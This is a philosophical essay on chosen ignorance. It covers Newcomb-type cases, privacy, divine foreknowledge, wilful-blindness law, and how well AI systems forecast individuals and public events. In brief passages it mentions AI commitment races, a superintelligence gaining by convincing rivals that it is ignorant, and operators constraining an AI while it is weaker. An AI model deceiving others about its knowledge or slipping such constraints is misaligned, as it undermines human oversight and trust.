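Sometimes another person has already acted on a prediction of what you would do with the knowledge. In Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box alone or together with $1,000 in plain view. A good predictor of your behaviour has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the news would be that you are doing it, so it favours taking only the opaque box. Suppose she offers you a look inside first, and her predictions are just as accurate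 for people who get this offer. Skyrms points out that someone who follows evidential decision theory will presumably refuse, because after looking he would take both whatever he saw, and doing so would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

Many philosophers reject evidential decision theory because of cases like this and judge an act only by what it would cause. Schwarz gives an example in which they too should refuse information. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would choose if you had no evidence about them, and put $1 in that one. A friend who secretly watched her offers you a note saying which box has the dollar, and you are 90 per cent confident that the note is right. You can expect to get the dollar if you don't read the note, but only 90 cents if you do, because you will follow it.

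### Committing before looking

Smith does badly in Chicken because swerving is the sensible response once he sees Jones going straight. A less sensible driver would do better. A commenter in the online discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* remarks that a rock resting on the accelerator can beat any intelligent opponent. Jones can't hope that the rock will swerve, so he has to swerve himself.

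Smith could try to imitate the rock by removing his steering wheel so that he can't swerve. If Jones finds out in time, he will swerve, and Smith will get 4. But Jones can do the same, and whoever learns that the other has already committed has to give way. Each therefore has a reason to commit before finding out what the other has done, but if both do so, they crash. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, called this the commitment races problem. He worried that agents who reason well about consequences might rush into commitments before thinking them through, with disastrous results.

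In a commitment race, not looking is a substitute for firmness. A driver who can't see the other car can't lose his nerve because of what it does. But if Smith could bind himself to go straight whatever he saw, he wouldn't need to be ignorant, and against a Jones who knew he was bound, he would get 4 instead of an average of 2.5. An agent that can reliably stop itself from looking can probably also keep from acting on what it sees. Strategic ignorance is therefore mainly useful to the unusual agent that can keep a resolution not to look but couldn't keep one to ignore what it saw.

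### When knowing is itself the harm

Schwarz's simplest counterexample involves no opponent. You would rather read a certain crime novel than a biography, but someone offers to tell you first who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, whoever the villain is, and you would read the biography instead. A reader of Schwarz's post suggested that reading the novel unspoiled is a different act from reading it spoiled. If so, the example would not contradict the theorem, because information that removes one of your options isn't really free. But the theorem would then give no argument against refusing knowledge that is harmful to have.

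Knowledge may harm the person it is about. Margaret Falls-Corbitt and F. Michael McLain argued in *God and Privacy* (1992) that respecting people includes respecting their privacy, so a good God would have a moral reason not to know everything he could about them. Suppose someone reads Ana's diary, tells nobody, and never acts on what he has learned. Even if Ana never finds out, most of us would still say that he wronged her, because it was up to her who knew those things. She has also lost the chance to confide in him, since she can't tell him a secret he already knows, and for the same reason nobody could ever confide in a God who knows every secret.

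Our reaction to the diary reader may come from experience of people who gossip or use what they learn, and God would do neither. We also do not think that everyone owes everyone else the same privacy. Parents do no wrong in knowing nearly everything about a baby, but they ought to knock on a teenager's door. So the argument depends on whether God's relation to adults is like a parent's relation to a baby or is more equal. Many believers find it comforting to be completely known, as in Psalm 139, and a God who cared about privacy could look into the minds of people who wanted him to.

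Privacy is a better reason not to know people's present thoughts than not to know their future choices. If Ana hasn't decided about the job, she has no decision yet to keep secret or share. A forecast based on her lease and her questions about schools uses facts that her colleagues might notice too. But some forecasts expose what a person has kept private. Someone who works out from Ana's habits that she is about to leave her husband has learned much the same thing as the diary reader.

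Other philosophers have objected to the attitude that goes with predicting people. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson contrasted seeing someone as a participant in a relationship, whom we can thank or resent, with seeing him as something to be managed or cured. If a friend promises to give up drinking and we reply with the relapse rate, we have moved some way towards the second attitude. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder go further in *Doxastic Wronging* (2019) and argue that a belief can wrong the person it is about. In one of their examples, a man who has been sober for eight months comes home smelling of wine that someone else spilled on his sleeve, and he can see that his wife thinks he has been drinking.

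The wife's belief is false, and an infallible God would never make that mistake. The objection is more troubling for forecasters who make such mistakes. The forecast that is right nine times in ten is worth 5.1 instead of 7, and it wrongly marks seven of every hundred people like Ana as failures. Because an inaccurate forecast is worth less and wrongs more people, the case for refusing it is stronger than the case for refusing a perfect one.

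Prediction is compatible with friendship, though. Schleiermacher's close friends predict each other all the time, and being able to do so is part of knowing someone well. The reply to the drinker seems wrong because the forecast has replaced listening to him. The remedy is to listen, which doesn't require giving up the forecast.

Knowing the future might also deprive the agent of feelings it would be good to have. In *Neoclassical Theism and the Problem of Foreknowledge and Passibility*, Mullins (2025) defends the view that God knows the whole future and people can still move him to anger or sympathy. Mullins distinguishes knowing that something is the case from knowing what it is like to experience it. A person can know that it rains in Spain without having felt rain there. Similarly, God could have always known that Ana would recover from an illness and still share her relief for the first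 time when she recovered. Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korcha's answer to the heretic works in a similar way.

Foreknowledge rules out surprise and presumably suspense, so Moltmann's God would lose something by knowing the future. But a reader who refuses to hear the ending of a novel risks nobody's welfare except her own. If God preferred suspense and so chose not to know whether Ana would make a fatal mistake, her patients could reasonably object.

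### Deliberating about a known choice

The idea that foreknowing one's own choice rules out deliberating about it goes back at least to Richard Taylor, who also told the story of Osmo. On his view, a governor who announces that his upcoming deliberations will lead him to reprieve Smith is confused about what deliberation is. Taylor imagines a bridegroom surrounded by preparations for his wedding. If he takes these as reliable signs that he is about to marry, he can't still be deciding whether to marry.

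Pendergraft (2014), in *Against deliberation restrictions*, denies that God needs to deliberate at all. A father whose son asks for a glass of water just fetches it without deliberating. On this view, people deliberate when they aren't sure which option is best, and God is always sure. The philosopher David Basinger had earlier argued, against Bruce Reichenbach, that a God who never had two equally attractive options would never choose freely. Pendergraft answers with the example of Silas, who is choosing between another cup of coffee and a glass of water. By Basinger's standard, Silas could choose the coffee freely if his reasons balanced exactly, but not if they favoured the coffee even slightly, which is implausible. But Pendergraft's claim that God is always sure which option is best doesn't resolve the cases Swinburne described, in which several options are equally good or each is less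 good than another. In such a case, God could be certain of all the facts and still have to choose an option.

Pendergraft also argues that one can deliberate while knowing the result. His example is Gavin, the last of many plaintiffs in a lawsuit to be offered a settlement. Each plaintiff before him has accepted but is sworn not to reveal the terms. Gavin has no reason to think he is different from the others, so he comes to know that he will accept too. He then enters the room and hears the terms for the first time. Pendergraft thinks Gavin can still weigh them, because he knows what he will do but hasn't yet decided what to do. The two usually go together because we tend to learn what we will do by deciding.

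A defender of Taylor could say that Gavin only thinks he knows. He would refuse the terms if they turned out to be dreadful, so he has to treat his forecast as provisional while he considers them. Pendergraft replies that this would have to be true of every such case, which nobody has shown. He also doesn't think certainty would stop Gavin from deliberating. On his view, when we are certain of something and can't deliberate about it, the obstacle is our lack of control over it. A voter who knows that a neuroscientist will force her to vote for a particular candidate can't deliberate about her vote, because her deliberation would have no effect. Gavin's deliberation does have an effect, because it leads him to accept the offer.

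Pendergraft seems right about this, but an agent can make only limited use of a forecast of its own choice. Suppose Gavin will do the opposite of whatever he learns he is going to do. Then no forecast that he knows about can be correct. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, proposes a rule against circularity in choices, modelled on the rules that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to avoid logical paradoxes, and draws consequences from it for predicting one's own choices. An agent can follow such a rule and still know a great deal. In Hunt's scheme, for example, God looks ahead only to see whether the conditions of his plans will be met, and decides what to do by drawing the conclusion.

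Even if Taylor is right, deliberation requires only temporary ignorance. God could decide in advance what he would do in every possible situation, and then look at the future with nothing left to deliberate about. He would need to stay ignorant only if he wanted to go on deliberating for its own sake.

### What unlimited power changes

An agent of unlimited power has less use for forecasts than we do. If it lost nothing by preventing Ana's mistakes, it could do so every time, and a forecast would be worth 0 instead of 7. The same is true if it could undo a mistake afterwards. Then if forecasting Ana harmed her even very slightly, that would be reason enough not to do it.

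But God's interventions may do harm that his power can't reduce. If someone always catches Ana's mistakes, she is never really responsible for her patients, and a God who wanted her to be might count each month of protection as a loss of 10. With a forecast, he could protect her in three months out of ten instead of all ten. Foreknowledge is therefore useful to a God who values people's independence, because it lets him leave them alone more often.

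Unlimited power also removes most of the strategic reasons for ignorance. An omnipotent driver has nothing to fear from a crash and could stop Jones's car if he wanted to. Jones might still exploit a God who was unwilling to see him hurt. Jordan argues that omniscience isn't the only divine attribute that can be a disadvantage in a game, and a known reluctance to hurt people seems to be another. Ignorance wouldn't protect God from this, because Jones would know that God could still respond after seeing what Jones had done. But a superintelligence with rivals of similar ability might benefit from strategic ignorance if it could convince them that it was ignorant.

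Respect for people's privacy is the reason that survives. However powerful God is, he can't both know Ana's secret already and wait for her to tell him. Her secret is therefore a better example than Jones's freedom of something God could know but might be better for not knowing. The secret already exists, so God could know it. Knowing it would not control Ana or take away her power to choose, but it would take from her the decision whether to share it. Rhoda could reply that having the greatest possible knowledge matters more to God's greatness than leaving Ana that decision. That is a judgement about which good is greater, and Falls-Corbitt and McLain could reasonably make the opposite one.

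## Keeping to the refusal and answering for its results

### When the stakes rise

An agent that declines to look can change its mind at any moment, and a single look ends its ignorance. If the agent declined in order to leave Jones free, forgetting the answer afterwards would be too late, so it has to refuse again every time it reconsiders. God has to avoid foreknowing whether Jones will mow on Saturday only until Saturday is over, but by then Jones and everyone else have new choices ahead of them.

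In the example of Ana's first month at the hospital, checking her work meant a loss of 10, a serious mistake meant a loss of 50, and she had a 0.3 chance of making one. A perfect forecast was worth 7. Suppose that forecasting Ana harms her by 8, whatever her job. The agent then refuses the forecast, because the harm exceeds the benefit by 1. If she moves to a ward where both losses are ten times larger, the forecast is worth 70 but the harm is still 8, so the agent looks.

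A much smaller rise would have had the same effect. If both costs are *k* times their original size, the forecast is worth 7*k*, which exceeds 8 once *k* is above about 1.14. The forecast that is right nine times in ten is worth 5.1*k*, so the agent would look at that one too once *k* passed 1.57.

An agent that weighs each case afresh is therefore unlikely to stay ignorant for long. If the stakes justify looking on one occasion in twenty, the chance that it gets through a hundred independent occasions without looking is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. When it looked, it would be following the same reasoning that made it refuse before, not giving in to temptation. But Ana could rely on its refusal only when little depended on her.

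Refusing to forecast would still be justified if the harm of forecasting grew with the stakes, since a harm of 80 would still outweigh a benefit of 70. Perhaps the harm of steering people grows this way, since it is worse to manipulate someone into selling her house than into mowing her lawn. But the harm to privacy doesn't seem to grow with the stakes, because someone who reads Ana's diary wrongs her about as much whether she looks after ten patients or a thousand.

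### Looking only in an emergency

A rule with an exception, such as "Don't look unless a disaster is coming," doesn't solve this if the disaster would result from somebody's choice, because the agent can't apply the rule without the knowledge it has refused. "Don't find out what Ana decides if it is bad news" has the same fault.

If a helper looked on the agent's behalf and raised an alarm only when necessary, the helper would still have forecast Ana, and the agent could infer from a month without alarms that she won't make a serious mistake. The agent might instead routinely ask one broad question, such as whether anyone at the hospital will kill a patient this year. It could follow that rule, but it would no longer be ignorant about what matters most, and a "yes" would give it a powerful reason to ask who.

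A rule that depends on present signs avoids the difficulty. Suppose the agent will look at Ana's future only if a colleague has reported a near miss, meaning an error that someone caught in time. Suppose also that colleagues report a near miss for 80 per cent of the people who are going to make a serious mistake, and for 10 per cent of the others. Out of every hundred people like Ana, 31 will have a report against them (24 who are going to fail and 7 who aren't). Six will fail without any report. At the higher stakes, the average costs for each person are as follows:

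| Policy | Checking and mistakes | Harm of forecasting | Total | Mistakes not prevented, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never look, and check everyone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Never look, and check anyone with a report | 61 | 0 | 61 | 6 |
| Look only if there is a report | 54 | 2.5 | 56.5 | 6 |
| Always look | 30 | 8 | 38 | 0 |

A report raises Ana's chance of failing from 30 to 77 per cent. Most of the saving comes from the reports, and looking at the forecast after a report adds only another 4.5. An agent with good present signs may therefore have little use for the forecast, though reading the signs is also a mild kind of forecasting. An agent that relies on reports gets no warning of one mistake in five.

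Hunt describes a disaster that might come without any sign. In his example, the authorities in some country will issue a warrant next week for the arrest of an underground church leader. A God who foreknows the warrant can't prevent it, but he can warn the leader in time. A God who waited for signs might notice that an official had grown suspicious, but if the authorities decided on a whim, he would learn of the warrant only when they issued it.

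The rule about reports also doesn't solve the original problem, because an agent that weighs each case will break the rule. When there is no report, Ana still has an 8.7 per cent chance of failing, with an expected loss of about 43. A perfect forecast would reduce the expected loss to about 9, so looking is worth roughly 35, far more than the harm of 8. The agent will therefore want to look exactly when the rule forbids it. To keep the rule, it needs something besides its judgement of each case.

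### Ways of binding oneself

The social theorist Jon Elster discussed self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Homer's story, Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. Elster says that people bind themselves when they carry out one decision to make it more likely that they will carry out another later. He also requires the first decision to set off a causal process in the outside world, so merely resolving to be firm doesn't count.

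Wax kept Ulysses's crew from hearing the Sirens' song, while ropes let Ulysses hear it but kept him from acting on it. If the only danger in knowing something is what one might do with it, the ropes are better, because Ulysses got to hear the song. An agent that wants to respect Ana's privacy needs something like the wax, because knowing her private affairs would intrude on her even if the agent never acted on what it knew.

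The ropes worked because Ulysses couldn't break them and the crew couldn't hear his orders to untie him. An outside constraint always depends on something the agent can't overpower or persuade. The people who run an AI might be able to constrain it like this, at least while it is weaker than they are.

An agent can also get rid of its ability to look. James Watson kept that ability when he asked not to learn about his APOE gene, since he could have ordered another test at any time. Even a temporary loss can be enough. If the agent would need two days to recover its ability and Jones is going to mow tomorrow, the agent can't foreknow the mowing even if it comes to want to.

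Some people don't need an external constraint to keep to a refusal to know. A person of settled character who finds a friend's diary open on the table closes it without working out what she might gain by reading it. Elster's definition of self-binding requires an external constraint, so it excludes her case. Other people also can't inspect her character, and she may not know herself what she would do if she thought the friend was planning a murder.

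An agent might instead adopt an unconditional rule and refuse to reconsider it. Catholic priests, for example, may not reveal what a penitent has told them in confession, even to prevent a crime. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that it can be rational to be "resolute", which means carrying out a plan because one adopted it, even when one would choose differently if starting afresh. This is most persuasive when the benefit depends on having no exceptions. If Ana will only speak freely to an agent that never forecasts her, a rule that allows forecasts in emergencies may be useless to her, because she can't tell what the agent will regard as an emergency. The drawback is that the agent will keep to the rule even when doing so leads to disaster.

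### Whether an omnipotent agent can bind itself

Mackie asked in 1955 whether an omnipotent being can make rules that then bind him. If he can, there will afterwards be something he can't do, and if he can't, there is already something he can't do. Mackie compared this to asking whether the British Parliament could forbid all later parliaments to nationalise the banks or to repeal that ban. He answered by distinguishing unlimited power to act from unlimited power to decide what powers things will have. A being with the second could use it to limit what he can do from then on. But no being that lasts through time can have both kinds of unlimited power.

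God could bind himself by giving up his ability to foresee what Jones will do. He would then no longer be omniscient even in Clarke's sense, which requires only the power to know. He would also be unable to look ahead if a disaster threatened. He could avoid this by keeping the power to restore the ability, but then he would not have bound himself.

Mawson, in *Divine Eternity*, takes a different view of omnipotence, which suggests that God can't bind himself at all. He defines an omnipotent being as one with the best possible set of powers, and points out that some abilities are liabilities, such as the ability to make a stone too heavy for oneself to lift. The ability to blind oneself permanently looks like another liability. Ulysses benefited from being able to have himself tied up, but only because he expected the Sirens' song to overcome his judgement. A God whose judgement nothing can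 overcome wouldn't need to bind himself for that purpose, though doing so might still help him to reassure other people.

Swinburne makes a more general point in his argument that causes can't come after their effects. However strong an agent is on Monday, he may change his mind before Friday, so nothing he does on Monday can finally settle what happens on Friday. Suppose God resolves on Monday not to look at Jones's choice. If Swinburne is right, God may still look on Friday. Tying himself up would not help, because an agent stronger than everything else could untie himself.

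But Swinburne means only that a change of mind is logically possible, and it may still be extremely unlikely. We rely all the time on people who could change their minds. For Jones to be free, it is enough that God never looks, even if he could.

A theologian can also reply that God will not change his mind because he is perfectly good. If God can't do evil, as Swinburne himself holds, then he will not look at the future when looking would be wrong, so he doesn't need to bind himself not to look.

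This answers the worry about weakness but not the one about rising stakes. In Mawson's description of open theism, God's character never changes and he always intends to do what is good, but his particular intentions change because what would be good depends on what people do and ask for. A perfectly good agent in Ana's hospital would refuse the forecast when it was worth 7 and look when it was worth 70, without any change in its character. If looking and not looking were equally good, God's goodness wouldn't determine which he did.

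God's goodness would guarantee a permanent refusal only if looking were always wrong. A promise not to look might make it wrong. Mawson discusses God's promise after the flood never to do anything similar again, and compares God to a policeman who promises never to arrest a certain man. The policeman then has to hope that the man won't do anything that forces him either to break his promise or to do less than he ought. A promise not to look would be easier to keep in one respect, because God wouldn't know which disasters he could have averted until they happened, whereas the policeman can see the crime he is failing to deal with. But every disaster would then give God a reason to regret the promise. Ibn Attar's God had a regret of this kind when he finally looked at the deeds of the wicked.

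### Wilful blindness in law

If an agent keeps to its refusal and a disaster follows, it can say that it didn't know. In law, avoiding knowledge of a likely wrong in order to deny having it is called wilful blindness, or wilful ignorance. English judges were rejecting it as an excuse by the 1860s.

The best-known recent American statement of the doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. The French company SEB had designed a fryer whose outside stays cool. A manufacturer called Pentalpha bought one overseas and copied all of it except the cosmetic features. Products sold overseas don't usually carry American patent markings, and Pentalpha's chief executive knew this because he held American patents himself. He then hired a lawyer to check whether Pentalpha's version infringed any patents, but didn't tell the lawyer it was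 a copy. The court could think of no reason for this except to be able to deny knowledge later.

The law required Pentalpha to have known that it was encouraging infringement. The court held that wilful blindness would suffice if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. This standard is stricter than recklessness, which requires only that the defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the court had never held that wilful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge. Simons (2022) complains that the opinion overlooks differences between courts. The Model Penal Code, for example, requires awareness of a high probability but no deliberate avoidance.

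Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in dissent that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and doubted that it is always as bad as knowledge. A lawyer who avoids finding out whether a client is lying about a shooting may be less to blame than one who knowingly helps him lie. Deborah Hellman had developed this kind of example in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009). She argues that a defence lawyer may be justified in not finding out whether a client is telling the truth, and so may a doctor whose patient might be exaggerating her pain. On her view, chosen ignorance is culpable only when the choice is unjustified.

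The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, gives the example of a chief executive who suspects that his managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the matter again. Courts usually justify punishing someone like this by saying that he is as culpable as if he had known. Sarch thinks this is true only in some cases, and he tries to explain which.

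Agule, in *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant*, explains this with the case of Charles Jewell. A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell money to drive a car into the United States. Jewell suspected something, gave the car a quick look and agreed. Customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana behind the back seat. According to Sarch, Jewell did two things wrong. He drove across the border knowing that he might be carrying drugs, and he broke the duty to find out more that people have when they realise that what they are about to do may harm legally protected interests. Both wrongs show disregard for the same interests, so a court may consider them together. When investigating would have been easy and there was no good reason not to, the two together can be as bad as knowingly smuggling drugs.

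Agule doubts that adding up the wrongs is enough. He imagines a Jewell who can't find out what is in the car but drives it more than 100 kilometres to the border, thinking several times on the way that it probably contains drugs and carrying on each time. This Jewell also passes up several chances to do the right thing, and may be as culpable as a smuggler who acts on impulse, but it would be odd to convict him of knowing what he didn't know. Gideon Yaffe's *The Point of Mens Rea* defends the law differently, using a formal model in which a person who fails to inquire gives other people's interests exactly as little weight as a person who knowingly commits the crime.

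Sarch's duty to inquire seems to apply to the agent in Ana's hospital, because the agent knowingly exposes patients to a risk by letting her treat them. The Supreme Court's "high probability" standard might not cover a 30 per cent chance that she will make a serious mistake, but Sarch says that a 30 or 40 per cent chance is enough for wilful ignorance. The agent's best defence is Hellman's, that it had a good reason not to look. At the original stakes, it can say that looking would have done Ana more harm than it was worth. At the higher stakes, it can't say this about Ana's case alone, so it has to argue that an unconditional rule does enough good elsewhere to make up for the harm it causes patients.

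The agent differs from Jewell in what it would have done with the knowledge. Alexander Greenberg, in his *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, suggests that ignorance excuses people only when it explains what they did. Someone who drives over a neighbour's dog because he didn't know it was asleep under his car has an excuse. If he does it because he is blind drunk, not seeing the dog is no excuse, since the drink explains what happened. Similarly, a shopkeeper who buys suspiciously cheap trainers and asks no questions buys them for the profit, not because he doesn't know they are stolen. By this test, the hospital agent has some excuse, since it would have protected the patients if it had known. But it still has to justify choosing not to know.

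### Ignorance as an excuse for selfishness

Experiments suggest that many people avoid knowledge for worse reasons. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Kuang, Dana and Weber asked people to divide small sums of money with a stranger. In the basic version, the person dividing the money, called the dictator, could choose $6 for himself and $1 for the stranger, or $5 each. About 74 per cent of dictators chose the equal split.

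In another version, the dictator could see that the first option would pay him $6 and the second $5, but not what either would pay the stranger. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, with $5 for the first option and $1 for the second. The dictator could click a button to find out which, for free. About 44 per cent didn't click. When the payments were the same as in the basic version, only 38 per cent of dictators chose the equal split. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the finding with a double-blind procedure in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*.

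Moradi and Nesterov's *First Show Me the Money* describes how the dictators saw their own payments before deciding whether to reveal the stranger's. They therefore knew which option they wanted an excuse to choose, and ignorance gave them one. Until a dictator clicked, the stranger could expect an average of $3 from either option, so taking the extra dollar seemed to hurt nobody.

In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined 56 results from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40 per cent of people avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. When people could avoid the information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. Those who chose to find out were 7 points more generous than those who were told automatically, probably because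 generous people are more likely to ask. Some participants may not have bothered to click, but Vu and colleagues think the results fit the idea that people look for excuses that let them keep thinking well of themselves.

The sums in these experiments were small, and a perfectly good agent would not want an excuse to be selfish. But the results give us a reason to be suspicious when an agent says it would rather not know, and to ask who gains from its ignorance. Sarch's chief executive saved the cost of an investigation and did nothing about the fraud. By contrast, the hospital agent that refuses a forecast and then pays to have everyone's work checked accepts the cost of its ignorance and still protects the patients. If it refused the forecast and skipped the checks, it would be behaving like the chief executive, however sincerely it spoke about Ana's privacy. The dictators could not take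 a similar precaution, because without clicking they could not tell which option was better for the stranger.

### What God would already know

Mawson gives an example of what could happen to a God who doesn't know the future. A pregnant Austrian woman is in danger of losing her child and prays for help. God saves the child, knowing that the child is extremely unlikely to do great harm, but he grows up to be Hitler. Mawson concludes that it is a matter of luck whether such a God does good, as opposed to meaning well.

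Swinburne's God could say that nobody could have known, but Willard's God could have looked. He might answer that he had no particular reason to suspect this child and so never had Sarch's duty to inquire. That seems fair for a single birth. But a God who watches over billions of births can be nearly certain that a few of the children will do terrible things, and he has chosen not to find out which.

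Hunt's objection applies to both Gods. He mentions a nephew who died of cancer at age one, and Sanders's brother, who died in a car accident. Hunt argues that a God who knew everything about the past and present knew more than enough to save the nephew, and that knowing the future as well would not make the death any harder to explain. The same is true of many crimes. A God who declined to foresee a murder would still see the murderer buy the knife, form the intention and raise his arm. Even if God could not have predicted what the infant Hitler would grow up to do, he would have known about the death camps while people were building them.

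Not knowing the future is a poor excuse for an omnipotent God, because he can act instantly on what he sees in the present. A weaker agent needs time to prepare. It can't bring in a colleague to check Ana's work once the patient has swallowed the wrong pill. It therefore has more to lose by refusing a forecast, and when something goes wrong, the agent is more likely to have needed the forecast to prevent it.

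## What it would take for an AI not to model people

Refusing to forecast people is a sacrifice only for an AI that can forecast them well. In the hospital example, a forecast of Ana's first month that was right nine times in ten was worth 5.1, while one that barely changed the odds was worth nothing. Current AI systems forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. They are worse at predicting what a particular person will say or do, but still much better than chance.

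### How well AI systems forecast people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. They made it by further training Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, keeping back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur gave an average probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57 per cent for specialised psychological models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training (geometric averages, calculated from the published log-likelihoods of −0.44, −0.56 and −0.58). Centaur also predicted choices better than a specialised model when the experimenters changed a familiar task about spaceships into one about magic carpets.

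In these tests, Centaur was given the participant's earlier choices in the same session, so it was partly extending a pattern. Its training data contain little about age, personality or background, and most of the participants came from rich Western countries, so it is better at predicting people in general than at telling Ana apart from anyone else. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to treating Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but accepts that it predicts some participants' decisions effectively. Anyone who wanted to steer people would need only the predictions, not a theory of the mind.

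Other researchers have tried to simulate particular individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study they have since updated with newer models, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers then asked a language model to predict each person's survey answers from varying amounts of information about that person, excluding the answers it had to predict.

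| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

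Demographic facts were hardly more useful than naming the most common answer, but the interview made a large difference. A better forecaster could beat the figure in the last row. Suppose a man answers a yes-or-no question at random, with an 88.4 per cent chance of saying "yes" each time. If he is asked twice, his answers will agree 79.5 per cent of the time (0.884² + 0.116²), but a forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 88.4 per cent of the time.

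The participants also played five games for real money, including one in which they could share a sum with a stranger. The interview and surveys didn't improve predictions of how they played. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and surveys, 0.27 with demographic facts alone, and 0.21 when the researchers predicted people's second choices from their first. The simulated people's choices were also too close to the ones that would earn them the most.

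AI systems have improved faster at forecasting public events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments with questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck, whereas the professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point lead means about a quarter of one per cent less. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

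The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdraws his judgement from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

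Most of these questions are about companies, governments and markets, where the quirks of individuals partly cancel out, so skill at answering them doesn't imply skill at predicting whether Ana will take a job. But an AI that can forecast elections and prices, and can also learn a good deal about a person from a two-hour conversation, already has some ability to model people that it could choose not to use.

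### Keeping quiet and not acting

An AI could refuse to state its forecasts of people or to act on them. It could also refuse to model individuals, to hold data about them, or to have the ability to forecast people at all.

Refusing to state forecasts is the weakest of these. If the AI expects Ana to make a serious mistake and tells nobody, no employer can turn her down because of the forecast, and she can't lose confidence by hearing it. But she also misses a warning she might have wanted. The forecast may come out anyway when she asks for advice. If she asks whether to sign a two-year lease near the hospital, an AI that expects her to leave within months can't advise her honestly without revealing it. And if the AI shares only encouraging forecasts, people can infer the discouraging ones from its silence, as they could when the clinic gave results only to non-carriers.

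An AI that keeps its forecasts to itself can still use them to steer people. The recruiter who phones candidates at home because more of them say yes that way doesn't need to tell anyone why. To avoid steering, the AI would also have to refuse to act on its forecasts. Its operators could, for example, leave each decision to a separate copy of the AI that hasn't seen the forecasts. They would then lose the benefit of the forecasts, which was 5.1 in Ana's first month if the forecasts were right nine times in ten.

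It is hard to say which forecasts such a rule should cover. Nearly everything an AI does for people depends on some expectation of how they will respond, if only that they will understand its words. If the rule covers only forecasts about named people, the separate copy may still have learned that telephone calls work better in general. It will then telephone Ana without any forecast about her in particular. This resembles Howsepian's suggestion that God might lack foreknowledge and still act as if he had it.

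The European Union already bans one narrow kind of forecast about people. Article 5 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits using or selling an AI system to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them (automatically processing personal data to evaluate them) or on judging their personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since that August companies that break it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

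An exception allows AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The police may therefore use AI to help investigate a man whom a camera recorded breaking into a shop, but not to predict from his age, address and temperament that he will be a burglar. Because the ban covers only predictions based "solely" on a profile, one that relies heavily on a profile but includes one other relevant fact might fall outside the ban. A general-purpose model that could make a banned prediction is also legal as long as nobody sells it or uses it for that purpose.

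### Not modelling individuals and not holding their data

A stronger refusal would be for the AI to model only people in general, not Ana. The designers could give it a list of simple models it may use, such as the average time a customer will wait in a queue, and rule out anything more detailed. This would protect Ana's privacy better than silence does, because the AI would never work out what a reader of her diary might learn. But it would treat her as a typical candidate even when she isn't one. It could still steer her, because the recruiter's figures for letters and telephone calls are averages over many candidates. A general model that can take Ana's circumstances into account is also very nearly a model of Ana, and Centaur becomes a limited model of a participant as soon as it reads their first few choices.

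The AI might also refuse to hold data about individuals. Judging by Park and colleagues' results, this would protect people's opinions fairly well, since without the interview or other survey answers the simulations were hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Refusing the data would have made no difference to the forecasts of what people did in the games. The AI would also have to ask people again for things they had already told it.

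An AI that did not model individuals could also still forecast how groups behave. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and predicts how groups of Europeans will answer survey questions. Its makers trained it without interviews or individual records. On questions they held back for testing, about 4.5 per cent of respondents would have had to answer differently for the prediction to match the real survey. Using the national result for every group would have given an error of about 5.6 per cent, so the gain was modest.

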